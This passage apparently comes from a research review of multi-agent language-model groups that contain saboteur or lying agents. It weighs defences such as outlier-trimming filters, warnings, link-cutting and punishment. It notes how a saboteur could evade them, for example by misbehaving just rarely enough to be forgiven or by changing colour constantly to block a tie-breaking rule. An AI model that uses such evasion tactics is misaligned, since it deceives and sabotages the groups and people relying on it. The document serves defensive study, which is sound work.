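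The planted cooperators cooperated less in these mixed groups than when all five agents had the same instructions, by 4 points for Qwen and 24 for Gemma. A simple program that always cooperates would avoid this drop but would be easier to exploit. Jung and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. It made Qwen cooperate more but did little for Llama.

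### When remedies work against each other

A remedy for one kind of bad member can make a group more vulnerable to another, as happened when internet providers removed the routing mark. Several remedies tested in experiments could conflict in similar ways.

A trimming filter discards unusual numbers, whether they come from a liar or from the only agent who is right. If nine fishing agents propose a catch of ten tonnes, and a tenth proposes four because it has seen that the fish are dying, a filter with *f* = 1 discards the proposal of four. Most of the groups that Anthropic tested already made too little use of facts that only one member knew, and a filter would make that worse. Scoring each answer on its merits avoids the problem only if the evaluators can recognise a good answer. In Jo and Park's published example, one correct answer scored 56 out of 100 and one wrong answer scored 83.

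Berdoz and colleagues found that agents can stall when warned about saboteurs. All the honest agents in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* received such a warning, even in runs without saboteurs, so the filter may have helped partly by offsetting harm from the warning. If a program removes suspicious messages, the agents may not need to be suspicious themselves. Testing the filter with and without the warning would show whether they do.

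Cutting links to defectors suits a public goods game, but it can undermine agreement. An agent needs at least 2*f* + 1 neighbours to trim safely against *f* liars, so one that drops from five neighbours to three can guard against only one liar instead of two. Partner choice also tends to gather cooperators into tight clusters, as it did in the experiments by Ren and colleagues. If few links remain between the clusters, trimming could prevent them from ever agreeing, as it did in the network in two halves.

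Punishment can also discourage useful random choices. When a network colouring task is gridlocked, an agent that briefly creates a conflict may help the whole group, but neighbours that punish conflicts or cut links would deter it. More forgiving agents would allow such experiments and honest mistakes, but a saboteur could exploit this by misbehaving just rarely enough to be forgiven.

Randomness that helps a group find a solution can disrupt that solution afterwards. The best rule that Jones and colleagues tested avoids this, but it makes an agent wait until its neighbours have stopped changing colour before it chooses randomly. A Byzantine neighbour could defeat the rule by changing colour constantly, so that the agent never makes the random choice that might get it unstuck.
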